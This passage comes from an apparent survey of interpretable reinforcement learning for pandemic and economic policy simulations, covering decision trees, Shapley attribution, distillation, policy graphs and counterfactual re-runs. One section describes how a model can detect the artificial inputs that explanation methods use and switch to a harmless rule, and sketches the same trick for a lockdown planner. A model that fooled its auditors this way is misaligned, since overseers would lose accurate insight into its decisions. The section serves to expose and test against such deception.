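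The flexible policy is a table learned by Q-learning. It divides the number of intensive-care patients into 200 ranges and stores a value for each of the four levels in each range. It can prescribe any level in any range, even a looser level when there are more patients, which the thresholds rule out.

Iannucci and colleagues compared the two in ten repetitions at each of three weights on the social and economic cost of restrictions:

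| Weight on restrictions | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Very close |
| 0.5 | Q-table higher |
| 0.8 | Q-table higher |

The Q-table's results also varied less. The article's text doesn't give the size of these differences, so it is hard to say whether they are large enough to matter to a government. Both policies kept far more intensive-care beds free than England's actual measures did, though this was in a simulation and measured by a reward the researchers had chosen.

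Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers searched for thresholds. To save time, they tried all the combinations only once, then searched only near the previous best. They note that a poor choice in the first few rounds could affect the rest of the epidemic. Both methods had the same computing time, but the Q-table used it more efficiently. A longer search might have found thresholds that performed nearly as well as the Q-table.

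The Q-table is also fairly transparent, although the researchers present the pair as a choice between transparency and performance. Anyone could print it as a strip of 200 cells, with a colour for each level of restrictions, and see at a glance where it departs from a simple threshold. Like the foot-and-mouth map, it is readable because the planner receives so little information.

The reward penalizes each day of a lockdown more heavily the longer the lockdown lasts. At the lowest weight, the penalty for the first day of a full lockdown equals that for 160 patients in intensive care, and the penalty for the tenth day equals that for 1,600. Neither the table nor the thresholds can take this into account, because neither receives the number of days the lockdown has lasted. This limitation may reduce the performance of both policies more than replacing the table with thresholds does. Adding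 the number of days as an input would turn the strip into a two-variable map, which an official could still read.

### How hard is it to find the best small tree?

Grand-Clément and colleagues also showed that finding the best tree policy is at least as hard as finding the best tree for sorting data into classes. That problem is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Programmers usually build trees greedily, choosing the best first question, then the best second question given the first, and so on. This approach passes over questions that are useful only in combination. According to *SPOT*, greedy methods often find reasonable trees for sorting data but can do arbitrarily badly.

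Exact search is possible when the tree is small and the decision is made once. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes trees that assign people to treatments. The program tries every tree of a given depth on the same fixed data, which takes more computation. RL is harder because changing a question in the tree also changes which situations arise later, so each tree needs its own simulations.

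In PandemicSimulator, it is feasible to test all of the smallest trees. Custode and Iacca's menu allows 208 questions. With one question and any of five stages in each of two leaves, there are $208 \times 5^2 = 5{,}200$ possible trees. Testing each in ten epidemics would take 52,000 epidemics, a little over twice as many as one run of evolution uses. Two questions allow about 10.8 million trees and three allow about 28 billion, which soon makes it impractical to test them all. But two of the ten runs of evolution ended with a one-question tree that scored −1.45, close to the best result. A ministry could test every one-question tree and be sure of finding the best one, apart from the effects of chance in the test epidemics.

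Policies can take other readable forms. Saulières describes mathematical expressions, short programs with conditions and loops, and state machines, which move between named phases when certain conditions hold. A state machine could have "outbreak" and "reopening" phases with a written condition for leaving each one, which would have made it much harder to overlook whether the restrictions ever end.

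### Does readability cost performance?

These studies give no single answer, partly because few of them compare a readable policy with an unreadable one under the same conditions. Probert and colleagues compared their map with fixed strategies. Using data on 807 patients in New York City, Grand-Clément and colleagues found that their tree could reduce excess deaths from ventilator shortages by up to 25 per cent compared with New York State's official guidelines or with serving patients in order of arrival. That is a strong argument for improving the official rules, but the tree and both alternatives are simple, so the figure does not show how much performance is lost by keeping a rule simple. Readability had a separate benefit here, because ethicists disagree about whether triage should take age into account, and the public can debate this only if the rule is visible.

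Results from general RL are mixed. *Evolutionary Optimization of Decision Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Custode, 2023) reports that evolved trees are competitive with the best known methods on standard test problems such as balancing a pole. Custode and Iacca also mention less encouraging results. One team trained soft trees, which give graded answers to each question so that they can be trained with gradients, but performance fell significantly when the team converted them into ordinary trees. Another used curved boundaries instead of simple thresholds, which worked well but made the trees hard to read. Evolved trees that played games from images did well only when the images had no noise.

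How much performance a readable policy loses seems to depend on how much the right action depends on details. A town-wide lockdown has five stages, and the planner sees only noisy, late counts, so fine distinctions between situations may help little. This would explain why a tree with one question did so well. In the culling problem, the network that saved the second cluster of farms did so by picking out two particular farms, which no rule based only on the number of infected farms and the area of the outbreak could have identified. Readable policies are therefore more promising for broad national measures than for deciding which school to close or which village to vaccinate first.

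Where details do matter, a tree can grow until it is no easier to read than a network. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem with shields, which are components that block unsafe actions. They replaced one huge tree with a hierarchy in which a small tree sorts situations into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe, and further small trees explain which actions are then allowed. These trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield, but a reader now sees the policy one case at a time. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) more directly cuts branches from trees copied from a neural network, and measures readability by the number of leaves. The best tree in PandemicSimulator has only three leaves, but it is still unclear whether its rules ever reopen the town.

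Having several planners adds another difficulty. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) notes that training a separate tree for each agent saves computation but reduces performance, because the trees do not coordinate. This could matter for a simulation with 51 governors, or one in which the simulated people also learn.

These recent papers are about RL in general. For agent-based models, the most useful experiment would be a modest comparison of a network with a set of small trees in PandemicSimulator, which is public. Researchers could give them all the same reward, choice of stages and number of training epidemics, then test them on new epidemics. If the network won by a wide margin, a government would know roughly how much performance it was giving up by insisting on a policy it could read.

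## Explaining a neural network after training

If a neural network clearly outperforms every small tree, a ministry may prefer to keep the network and explain it with a separate method. Input attribution divides the credit for a single decision among the network's inputs. A whole-policy summary is something people can read in place of the network, such as a tree, a list of rules or a graph.

### Dividing the credit for a lockdown

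The best-known attribution method uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here it divides the change in the probability of a lockdown among the network's inputs.

Take an invented policy with two inputs, infections and hospital load. Today it orders a lockdown with probability 0.9. An analyst works out the average probability when the policy has only some of today's figures:

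| Inputs available | Probability of lockdown |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Infections only | 0.6 |
| Hospital load only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

We now reveal the inputs one at a time. Infections raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 if they come first, and from 0.5 to 0.9 if they come second. Their Shapley value is the average increase over the two orders, which is 0.4. Hospital load adds 0.3 in either order, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.7, the full difference between 0.2 and 0.9.

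The order matters when the inputs partly repeat each other. If the probability with both were 0.8, infections would add 0.4 when revealed first but only 0.3 when revealed second, and their value would be 0.35. For $n$ inputs, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $C$ is a subset that excludes input $i$, and $v(C)$ is the average probability when only the inputs in $C$ are available. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $C$ come before $i$.

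A minister would learn that infections mattered more than hospital load on day 40, but not how far infections would have to fall before the policy lifted the lockdown.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) describes two further uses of the formula. One divides credit for the policy's forecast of its total reward among its inputs. The other measures how much reward the policy would actually lose if it had to act in one situation without a given input. The second measure is closer to the minister's concerns because it shows how much reward depended on knowing the hospital figure on day 40. But like a Q-value, it is a single number that combines overcrowding and restrictions.

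The calculation also becomes enormous, because each extra input doubles the number of groups. The twelve inputs in PandemicSimulator make 4,096 groups, which is manageable, but the 240 inputs of a 20-day history make about $1.8 \times 10^{72}$. Beechey and Şimşek therefore train one neural network to estimate $v(C)$ for any group and another to produce the Shapley values directly. They could compare the estimates with exact answers in a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 would mean a typical error of 0.1, which is a third of the credit for hospital load in the example above.

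In the largest version, with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training converged after about 1.2 million updates for one network and 0.7 million for the other. Nobody can calculate the exact values for a game of that size, so the researchers could check only for convergence. A minister would be relying on one neural network to explain another. Beechey and Şimşek write that user studies are still essential.

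### Epidemics that cannot happen

A network cannot run with a blank input, so the analyst must replace each hidden value with another. A simple method is to take each replacement from a different recorded day. This goes wrong when the inputs constrain one another, like the four population shares (susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated) that Trott and colleagues gave their simulated governors.

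Suppose 50 per cent of the population is susceptible today, 5 per cent infected, 25 per cent recovered and 20 per cent vaccinated. The analyst keeps the infected and recovered shares but replaces the other two with their values from the first week, 98 per cent susceptible and zero vaccinated. The four shares now add up to 128 per cent. A neural network would never have received such figures in training, so its response could be almost anything, but the analyst would still include that response in the average.

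Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, use a method that avoids this by filling the gaps only from situations the policy really reaches:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s').$$

The first factor is the probability that the policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given the figures the analyst has kept, $s_C$. The second is the probability that the policy then chooses action $a$. If 5 per cent of people are infected and 25 per cent have recovered, the other two shares would come from days with those same figures, so the four shares would always add up to 100 per cent. In practice, few recorded days may match, and the analyst has to estimate the rest.

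### Credit for inputs the network ignores

Realistic filling creates a different problem when two inputs carry the same information. In the governors' simulation, deaths always equal 2 per cent of recoveries. If a network decides whether to ease restrictions from the number of recoveries alone, its probability of easing might be 0.2 when neither number is known and 0.8 when recoveries are known. Recoveries can be calculated from deaths, so knowing deaths also raises the probability to 0.8. Each input adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3, even though the network ignores deaths.

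A third input with the same information would reduce each share to 0.2. An unrelated input with a share of 0.25 would then rank first, even though the three inputs with information about recoveries have a combined share of 0.6.

Borrowing each value separately would correctly give deaths no credit, but it would require running the network on towns where deaths and recoveries don't match. An analyst therefore has to choose between testing the network on impossible situations and crediting inputs it doesn't use. Either choice can be defended, because borrowing values separately shows which inputs the network uses in its calculation, and filling them in realistically shows which information is correlated with its decisions.

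The difference could be serious for a public measure. Suppose one network relies on recoveries and another on deaths, and they behave identically in the simulation. If a new treatment then halves the death rate, the first network behaves as before, but the second responds as if half as many people had recovered and may keep restrictions in place too long. Realistic filling would have given both networks the same explanation.

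An analyst who knows about the duplicates can treat them as a single input, which would receive the full 0.6. This corrects the ranking but doesn't show which of the two figures the network uses. To find that out, someone would have to change the death rate in the simulator and run both networks again.

### Copying a network into a tree

Some researchers instead train a decision tree to imitate the whole network, a process called distillation. The trees that Custode and Iacca evolved, by contrast, learned directly from the reward.

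The simplest approach is to run the network through many simulated epidemics, record the inputs and action for each day, and fit a decision tree to the records. But the tree will make some mistakes that lead to situations the network never got into. If the tree tightens restrictions a week late, the town may have 80 infections and an open school. The records contain no example of what to do next, so the tree is likely to make further mistakes.

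In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the network and record its inputs and actions.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree govern new epidemics and record the situations that result.
4. Run the network on each of these situations to find the action it would have chosen, and add the answers to the records.
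5. Fit a new tree to all the records, and repeat from step 3.

If a copy trained only on situations the network itself reached errs on a small share $\varepsilon$ of days, its performance gap with the network over $T$ days can grow in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$ in the worst case. DAgger can bring this closer to $T\varepsilon$ when a single mistake is recoverable. The difference is large over 120 days, but a late lockdown may not be recoverable.

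VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, also takes into account how much each mistake would matter. It samples situations for the tree's training data in proportion to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the value of the network's choice, $V(s)$, and that of the worst available action. If the action values on a quiet day are −3.1 and −3.2, the weight is 0.1. If they are −3 and −9 on the day an outbreak takes off, the weight is 6, and the tree's training data will contain that situation about 60 times as often. The weights are only as good as the action values, which can be badly wrong even in a policy that behaves well.

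According to Saulières, VIPER's trees perform as well as the original networks, and researchers have used them to check properties such as whether a player of the video game Pong can ever lose. A later method, MoËT, combines several trees, using a formula to decide how much each one counts. Combining trees let MoËT match the network more closely and earn more reward than VIPER, but made the result harder to read. MAVIPER copies several agents into trees while accounting for how they coordinate, which could help in a simulation with many governors.

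### Rules that allow for ties

A list of rules can be shorter than a tree. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) extract rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". They suggest that people could use RL to explore strategies, such as ways to prevent a dangerous infectious disease, before deciding whether to adopt one. Their experiments use a grid puzzle and a Mario game.

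Their main idea is to record every action that the network rates as about equally good. On the grid, an agent walks to the top right corner, and in most squares moving up is as good as moving right. If the records contain only one of these, picked at random, a program has to write extra rules for differences that mean nothing. The researchers instead score a possible rule by

$$\frac{\hat{E}}{E}\left(\frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{E}} - \frac{P}{E}\right),$$

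where $E$ is the number of recorded situations and $\hat{E}$ the number the rule covers. $P$ and $\hat{P}$ count the situations in which the rule's action is acceptable, among all the records and among those it covers. Suppose a rule for stage 3 covers 40 of 120 days. Stage 3 is acceptable on 36 of those 40 days and on 60 days overall. The score is $\frac{1}{3}(0.9 - 0.5)$, or about 0.13, and it rewards rules that are both accurate and widely applicable.

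Coppens and colleagues report that a few rules captured the Mario policy. An official would have another reason to want ties recorded. If the network rates stages 2 and 3 equally on day 40, the official can choose between them on other grounds, such as schooling.

### Policy graphs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a policy as a graph. Each node is a group of similar situations in which the policy takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The graph therefore shows what is likely to happen next, which a tree or a list of rules does not.

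A program first sorts the recorded situations by the action the policy takes. It then splits the groups by yes-or-no features, such as whether the hospital is full, starting with the feature that makes the most difference to future reward:

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}.$$

Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average expected future rewards without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of situations in each case. Suppose the hospital is full on 20 per cent of the days in the stage 3 group. The expected reward is −8 on those days and −3 on the others, so the importance is $5 \times 0.4 = 2$. If another feature is present on half the days and changes the reward from −3.8 to −4.2, its importance is 0.2. The program first splits the group by whether the hospital is full, and it stops splitting when no remaining feature has much importance. Finally, it counts how often each group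 leads to each other group.

A minister might learn from such a graph that once the town is at stage 3 with a full hospital, the hospital has a 10 per cent chance each day of having space again. This partly shows what the planner's decision leads to. But the graph gives the same 10 per cent on the first day of a lockdown as on the thirtieth, because it assumes that the next step depends only on the current group. People reach the hospital some time after they are infected, so this assumption fits an epidemic poorly.

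Topin and Veloso's graph could group together situations that lead to different closures. They take similar expected rewards as a sign that the policy treats two situations alike, but a long, mild closure and a short, severe one can have the same expected reward.

Saulières mentions other policy graphs. In one, called CAPS, each node includes a sentence in ordinary language. Another can be used to answer predefined questions, including why the policy did not take a particular action, but its designers have to write descriptions of the situations by hand.

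### Why 95 per cent agreement can mislead

Researchers usually judge a copy by its fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the original:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of test situations, $\pi$ is the network and $\hat{\pi}$ is the copy. The term in the sum is 1 when the network and the copy agree and 0 when they don't.

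Suppose the planner in PandemicSimulator raises restrictions three times during a 120-day epidemic, lowers them three times, and leaves them unchanged on the other 114 days. A copy that always leaves restrictions unchanged would agree with the planner on 95 per cent of days without ever imposing any.

The agreement figure also depends on whether the network or the copy controlled the restrictions when the researchers collected the test situations. If the copy controls them, infections rise in a town with no restrictions, and the network would tighten them on many of those days, so agreement would be much lower. A ministry should therefore ask for the agreement figure from simulated epidemics in which the copy controls the restrictions, and for a separate figure covering the days when the network changes them.

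Coppens and colleagues recognise that a wrong action can be disastrous in one situation and barely noticeable in another. After extracting rules, they run them in the environment and refine them based on how well the rules perform.

A high score in the simulator does not make a copy a good explanation, because a copy that earns much more reward than the network must be doing something different. A ministry that plans to keep the network needs a faithful copy. If it plans to use the copy instead, it needs one with a high score, and should then compare that copy with trees trained directly.

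### Turning Shapley values into a policy

A recent line of work tries to join the two families by using Shapley values to build a readable policy. Li and colleagues started it with a method that later papers call SILVER. They ran a trained network for 100 episodes and calculated a Shapley value for every input in each situation. They then grouped situations with similar Shapley values, making as many groups as there are actions. They looked for situations on the border between two groups, where the network should be close to switching between actions, and fitted a weighted sum to them.

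One of their tests was CartPole, in which a cart has to move left or right to keep a pole upright. The rule copied from one network was

$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018,$$

where $x$ and $\dot{x}$ are the cart's position and speed, and $\theta$ and $\dot{\theta}$ are the pole's angle and the speed at which it is turning. The cart goes left if $f$ is positive and right otherwise. If the pole leans 0.1 to the right and everything else is zero, $f$ is about −0.13 and the cart moves right, back under the pole. Rules copied from three networks all reached the maximum score of 500 in ten test episodes. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley, two of the three copies did better than the originals and one did slightly worse.

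These tasks have two actions and at most four inputs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, with nine actions, and Road Runner, with 18. Another network first compressed each screen into 16 numbers. With so many actions, the Shapley values no longer showed which action belonged to a border situation, so the researchers used the original network's action. The method finds one border situation for each pair of actions, so the Ms. Pac-Man copies were built from only 36 examples from 1,000 episodes.

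In both games, how often a copy agreed with the original network was a poor guide to how well it played. A copy of one Ms. Pac-Man network agreed with it 82.9 per cent of the time but played badly. A tree copied from a Road Runner network agreed with it only 54.7 per cent of the time but scored higher than the original.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the search for borders and fitted each copy to every situation the network had visited. They added LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently. The table shows each copy's score as a percentage of the original network's. DQN, PPO and A2C are the algorithms that trained the networks.

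| Task | Network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | About 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | About 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | About 0 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | About 0 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

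The table leaves out the A2C networks for the two Atari games because they made the same move throughout, which any copy can match.

Logistic regression has the same form as the log-linear policy of the simulated governors. Linear regression produces one number and rounds it to the number of an action, which treats the actions as ordered. That makes no sense for moves in a game, but lockdown stages have a natural order, so linear regression might copy a lockdown policy better than a game-playing one.

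For the DQN network in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the original in 78.0 per cent of situations and logistic regression in 73.0 per cent. However, the tree earned less than half of the network's score, while logistic regression earned almost twice as much as the network. Qian and colleagues conclude that the score should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That ranking suits someone who wants a policy to use, but a copy that scores almost twice as much as the original network explains that network poorly.

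The 2026 method calculates Shapley values, but only to explain the role of the inputs. It produces the readable policies by training them to imitate the network in situations recorded from the network's own runs, without DAgger's extra rounds. The lack of these rounds may be one reason the LunarLander copies did so badly, since the researchers attribute the crashes under linear regression to errors that build up over an episode. The scores come from the full trees, which Qian and colleagues cut to three levels of questions in print so that people could read them.

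### A study of people reading the tree

Qian and colleagues recruited 30 people with training in RL for their 2025 study, and the 2026 paper describes a study with 50 participants. Both used a tree for Ms. Pac-Man. Participants received the values of some inputs, followed the tree and wrote down the action it led to. The researchers recorded how long participants took and how often they were right. After four such questions, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. In a separate task, they watched pairs of game clips, one from the network and one from the readable policy, and rated their trust in each player.

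The design tests whether people can follow a tree, which is a fair test of readability but provides little evidence of whether they understand the policy. In one question, feature 2 is 6,909.615, feature 4 is 2,007.798 and feature 12 is 15,111.683. Nobody knows what these features stand for, as the researchers acknowledge, so a participant could answer every question correctly without learning anything about Ms. Pac-Man. A lockdown tree would have an advantage because its inputs would have plain names.

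The study also can't show whether trust was deserved. Calibrated trust means relying on a system more when it is more reliable, so testing it would require people to compare good and bad trees, but this study used only one tree. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves comprehension and trust, but they give the 2026 results only as charts. The participants also seem to have read the tree from the 2025 paper instead of the new one. Their questions use the same three features as the older tree, with values in the thousands, whereas the new tree begins with features 13, 7 and 11 and has thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08.

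### Games, control tasks and policy models

None of the studies described so far in this section tested its method in an agent-based model of public policy.

| Method | Source | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Shapley values | Beechey and Şimşek | Mastermind, grid puzzles |
| Shapley values turned into rules | Li and colleagues | CartPole, MountainCar |
| Copies of Atari networks, 2025 | Qian and colleagues | Ms. Pac-Man, Road Runner |
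| Copies fitted to all visited situations, 2026 | Qian and colleagues | The same two games, CartPole, LunarLander |
| VIPER | Saulières | Pong, CartPole |
| Rule extraction | Coppens and colleagues | Grid puzzle, Mario |
| Policy graphs | Topin and Veloso | A family of artificial problems |

The closest examples from policy ABMs are simpler. Probert and colleagues recorded which farms their network selected for culling, and Gaur and colleagues used a software library to rank training algorithms.

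Some of the difficulties in games would disappear in PandemicSimulator, which has no images to compress. Others would get worse, because actions take longer to show their effects. In the pole-balancing task, the pole falls within seconds of a bad move, while a late lockdown fills the hospital weeks afterwards. Copying PandemicSimulator's planner into a decision tree with DAgger would be a small experiment.

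### Unstable and manipulated explanations

A plausible explanation can change even when the decision does not. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The network still gave each picture the same label, but the parts that attribution methods highlighted as important changed a great deal. In the taxi experiment by Gross and colleagues, networks that behaved identically had different input rankings.

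An explanation can also stay the same when it should change. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones. Some explanation methods still highlighted almost the same parts of the picture, so their output could not have depended much on what the network had learned. Other methods passed. Analysts can use this simple test to rule out the worst methods.

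Developers could use explanations to mislead people on purpose. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a model that judged real defendants by race alone. The attribution methods LIME and SHAP run a model on many artificial inputs, which often look unlike real data. The researchers added a detector for such inputs, and the model switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector found one. As a result, the explanations usually named an irrelevant feature as the most important.

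The same trick would be easy with the governors' inputs, because the detector would only have to check whether the four population shares add up to 100 per cent. A planner could respond to the calendar in real use and to infections whenever the shares don't add up, and an attribution based on borrowed values would then attribute its decisions to infections. Filling in missing inputs only with values that form realistic situations would defeat this version of the trick but bring back the problem of duplicate inputs.

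Defenders of post-hoc methods can fairly reply that two explanations may differ because they answer different questions, and that an imperfect explanation can still suggest what to test. Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen made the second point in a 2020 study of networks that play Atari games. Other researchers had inferred the networks' goals from highlighted parts of the screen. Atrey and colleagues changed the games to test such inferences and found that the networks often did not behave as predicted. They recommended using the highlights to form hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses with experiments.

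A ministry with a simulator can test an attribution method's explanation by changing the inputs. If the method attributes the day 40 lockdown mostly to infections, an analyst can lower the infection figure, keep the other inputs consistent with it, and see whether the planner still orders the lockdown. The test is more convincing if outsiders can repeat it, because a ministry that controls both the network and its explanation could mislead people about either.

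## Re-running the simulation and putting reasons into words

An analyst with a simulator can also change the planner's decision while leaving its inputs unchanged. For example, the analyst can do what nobody can do in a real epidemic and run it twice, once with the planner's decision on day 40 and once with the town staying at stage 1, then compare the results.

### Two versions of day 40

The procedure has five steps:

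1. Run the epidemic to day 40 and save the full state, including who is infected.
2. In one copy, let the planner move to stage 3, as it chose to.
3. In another copy, force it to stay at stage 1.
4. After that, let the learned policy choose every measure in both copies.
5. Repeat with many random seeds and compare the average outcomes.

If $s$ is the saved state, the average difference in total discounted reward is an estimate of

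$$\Delta = Q^{\pi}(s, \text{stage 3}) - Q^{\pi}(s, \text{stage 1}).$$

Re-running the simulation gives the true action values in the simulator, which a critic network only approximates. The runs also record each epidemic in full, so the minister can see how many people died and when the school reopened.

Step 4 can mislead because a planner that is free to act again on day 41 will probably move to stage 3 that day. The two copies will then differ by a single day of restrictions, and the analyst will find that the decision hardly mattered. That is the right answer if the minister wants to know the effect of waiting one day. To learn the effect of waiting two weeks, the analyst has to force stage 1 for two weeks before returning control to the planner.

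The saved state also includes infections that the tests missed. If the town had a large hidden outbreak on day 40, stage 3 may save many lives in the runs, even though most towns with the same test results had small outbreaks and did not need it. To judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, the analyst should start runs from many saved states with similar test results, including those with small outbreaks.

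None of this takes much computing. At the speed Kompella and colleagues reported, the last 80 days of an epidemic in the town of 1,000 take 48 seconds to simulate, so 100 pairs of runs would take under three hours on one processor core. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool of this kind that lets policymakers intervene in a running simulation of language-model agents and compare the branches.

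### Giving both versions the same luck

Chance strongly affects an outbreak in a small town and can hide the effect of one decision. Analysts can remove much of this noise by using the same random seed for both versions of the simulation. The death counts in this table are invented.

| Seed | Deaths, stage 1 | Deaths, stage 3 | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
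| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 2 |

For $n$ pairs, the variance of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_3) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_3^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_3}{n},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_3$ are the standard deviations of deaths in the two versions and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Here the variances are 11.3 and 10.0, and the correlation is 0.97 because a bad epidemic at stage 1 is also bad at stage 3. The formula gives $(11.3 + 10.0 - 20.7)/4$, or about 0.17, so the standard error is 0.4 lives. With unrelated seeds, the correlation would be zero and the standard error 2.3 lives, which is larger than the effect itself.

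Setting the same seed is not always enough. Many programs take all their random numbers from one long list. If stage 3 closes the school, the program stops drawing contacts between pupils, and every later event gets a different number than it would have at stage 1. The two towns soon differ by chance as well as because of the closure. Using a separate list for each person or each kind of event prevents this.

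Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested pairing in TaxAI, an economic ABM in which 100 households learn how much to work and save while a government learns to set taxes. Sharma trained the government with and without the power to pay a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Each pair is therefore two whole training runs rather than two branches from one saved state. The table shows the estimated effects of the basic income when the government's reward combined output and equality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.

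| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, wealth | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Gini coefficient, income | −0.022 | −0.044 to 0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

With pairing, Sharma could conclude that the basic income reduced wealth inequality. An analysis that ignored the pairing could not rule out an increase and would have needed about 20 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

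The correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The lowest was for wealth inequality when the government was rewarded only for GDP, and in that case even the paired interval included zero. Pairing gives no benefit when the correlation is zero, and it increases the variance when the correlation is negative.

Sharma suggests that the correlations are high because training settles into one of a few tax regimes, and the seed largely determines which one, with or without a basic income. For average GDP, the typical gap between two runs with the same seed was usually less than 15 per cent of the variation between seeds. This helps a researcher who wants to estimate the average effect of a basic income, but it is less reassuring for a ministry that has trained only one planner, since a different seed might have produced a different tax regime.

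### Separating the parts of the reward

A difference in total reward has the same weakness as a Q-value, because it doesn't show what the planner gained and what it gave up. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. If the reward is a weighted sum of several parts, the action value is the same weighted sum of their future totals:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c w_c\, Q^{\pi}_c(s,a).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_c$ is the expected future total of part $c$, and $w_c$ is its weight. Take the earlier example, in which stage 3 was worth −3.1 and stage 1 was worth −3.2. With invented figures for the three parts of PandemicSimulator's reward, already multiplied by their weights, the comparison might be:

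| Part of the reward | Stage 3 | Stage 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital overcrowding | −0.60 | −1.40 | +0.80 |
| Restrictions | −2.38 | −1.74 | −0.64 |
| Changes of stage | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Total | −3.10 | −3.20 | +0.10 |

The minister can now see that, if discounting is ignored, stage 3 is expected to prevent 20 patient-days above hospital capacity in exchange for the equivalent of a little over six days of full lockdown. The choice is also sensitive to the weights. If the designers had given overcrowding one-eighth less weight and the planner's later behaviour had stayed the same, the two stages would have tied.

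The reward in PandemicSimulator includes neither deaths nor money, so decomposing it cannot produce a forecast of either. An analyst can still count deaths in the two versions of the epidemic, and could estimate economic losses by assigning a cost to each day that shops are closed. Decomposition is better suited to the simulated US states, because their reward already has a health index based on deaths and an economic index based on output.

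Researchers can also build decomposition into training. In 2019, Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues trained systems that learned a separate action value for each part of the reward and chose the action with the highest sum. Comparing these values, which are the system's predictions, with the results of counterfactual runs in the simulator can expose a mistake. If the planner predicted that stage 3 would prevent 20 patient-days of overcrowding but the runs show only five, it tightened restrictions because of a bad forecast, much as Yau and colleagues' blackjack player stopped taking cards too early.

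### Precise answers about the wrong town

All these answers are true of the simulator, which may differ from the world in ways that affect both versions of the epidemic. For example, if real people would stop complying during a long lockdown, runs in PandemicSimulator will overstate the lockdown's benefit.

Pairing can make errors in the simulation's assumptions easier to overlook. A standard error of 0.4 lives measures only random variation within the simulation, and running another thousand pairs would shrink it without correcting those errors. The computing time is better spent repeating the comparison under different assumptions. If stage 3 saves two lives with full compliance and none when compliance falls after a month, the minister learns that the benefit depends on sustained compliance.

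### AXIS and the lane change

Explaining a policy by re-running the simulation requires choosing which alternatives to simulate and interpreting the results. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, use a language model for both. They tested their system, AXIS, only on simulated driving.

A user might ask why a car changed lanes. The language model receives the question and a description of what the car observed. It can then query the simulator to remove a vehicle, add one, force one to act differently at a given moment, or look up what one was doing. The simulator runs the altered scene, and a program turns the resulting movements and the parts of the reward into text. The model drafts an explanation and can send another query, for up to ten rounds, before it writes the final version.

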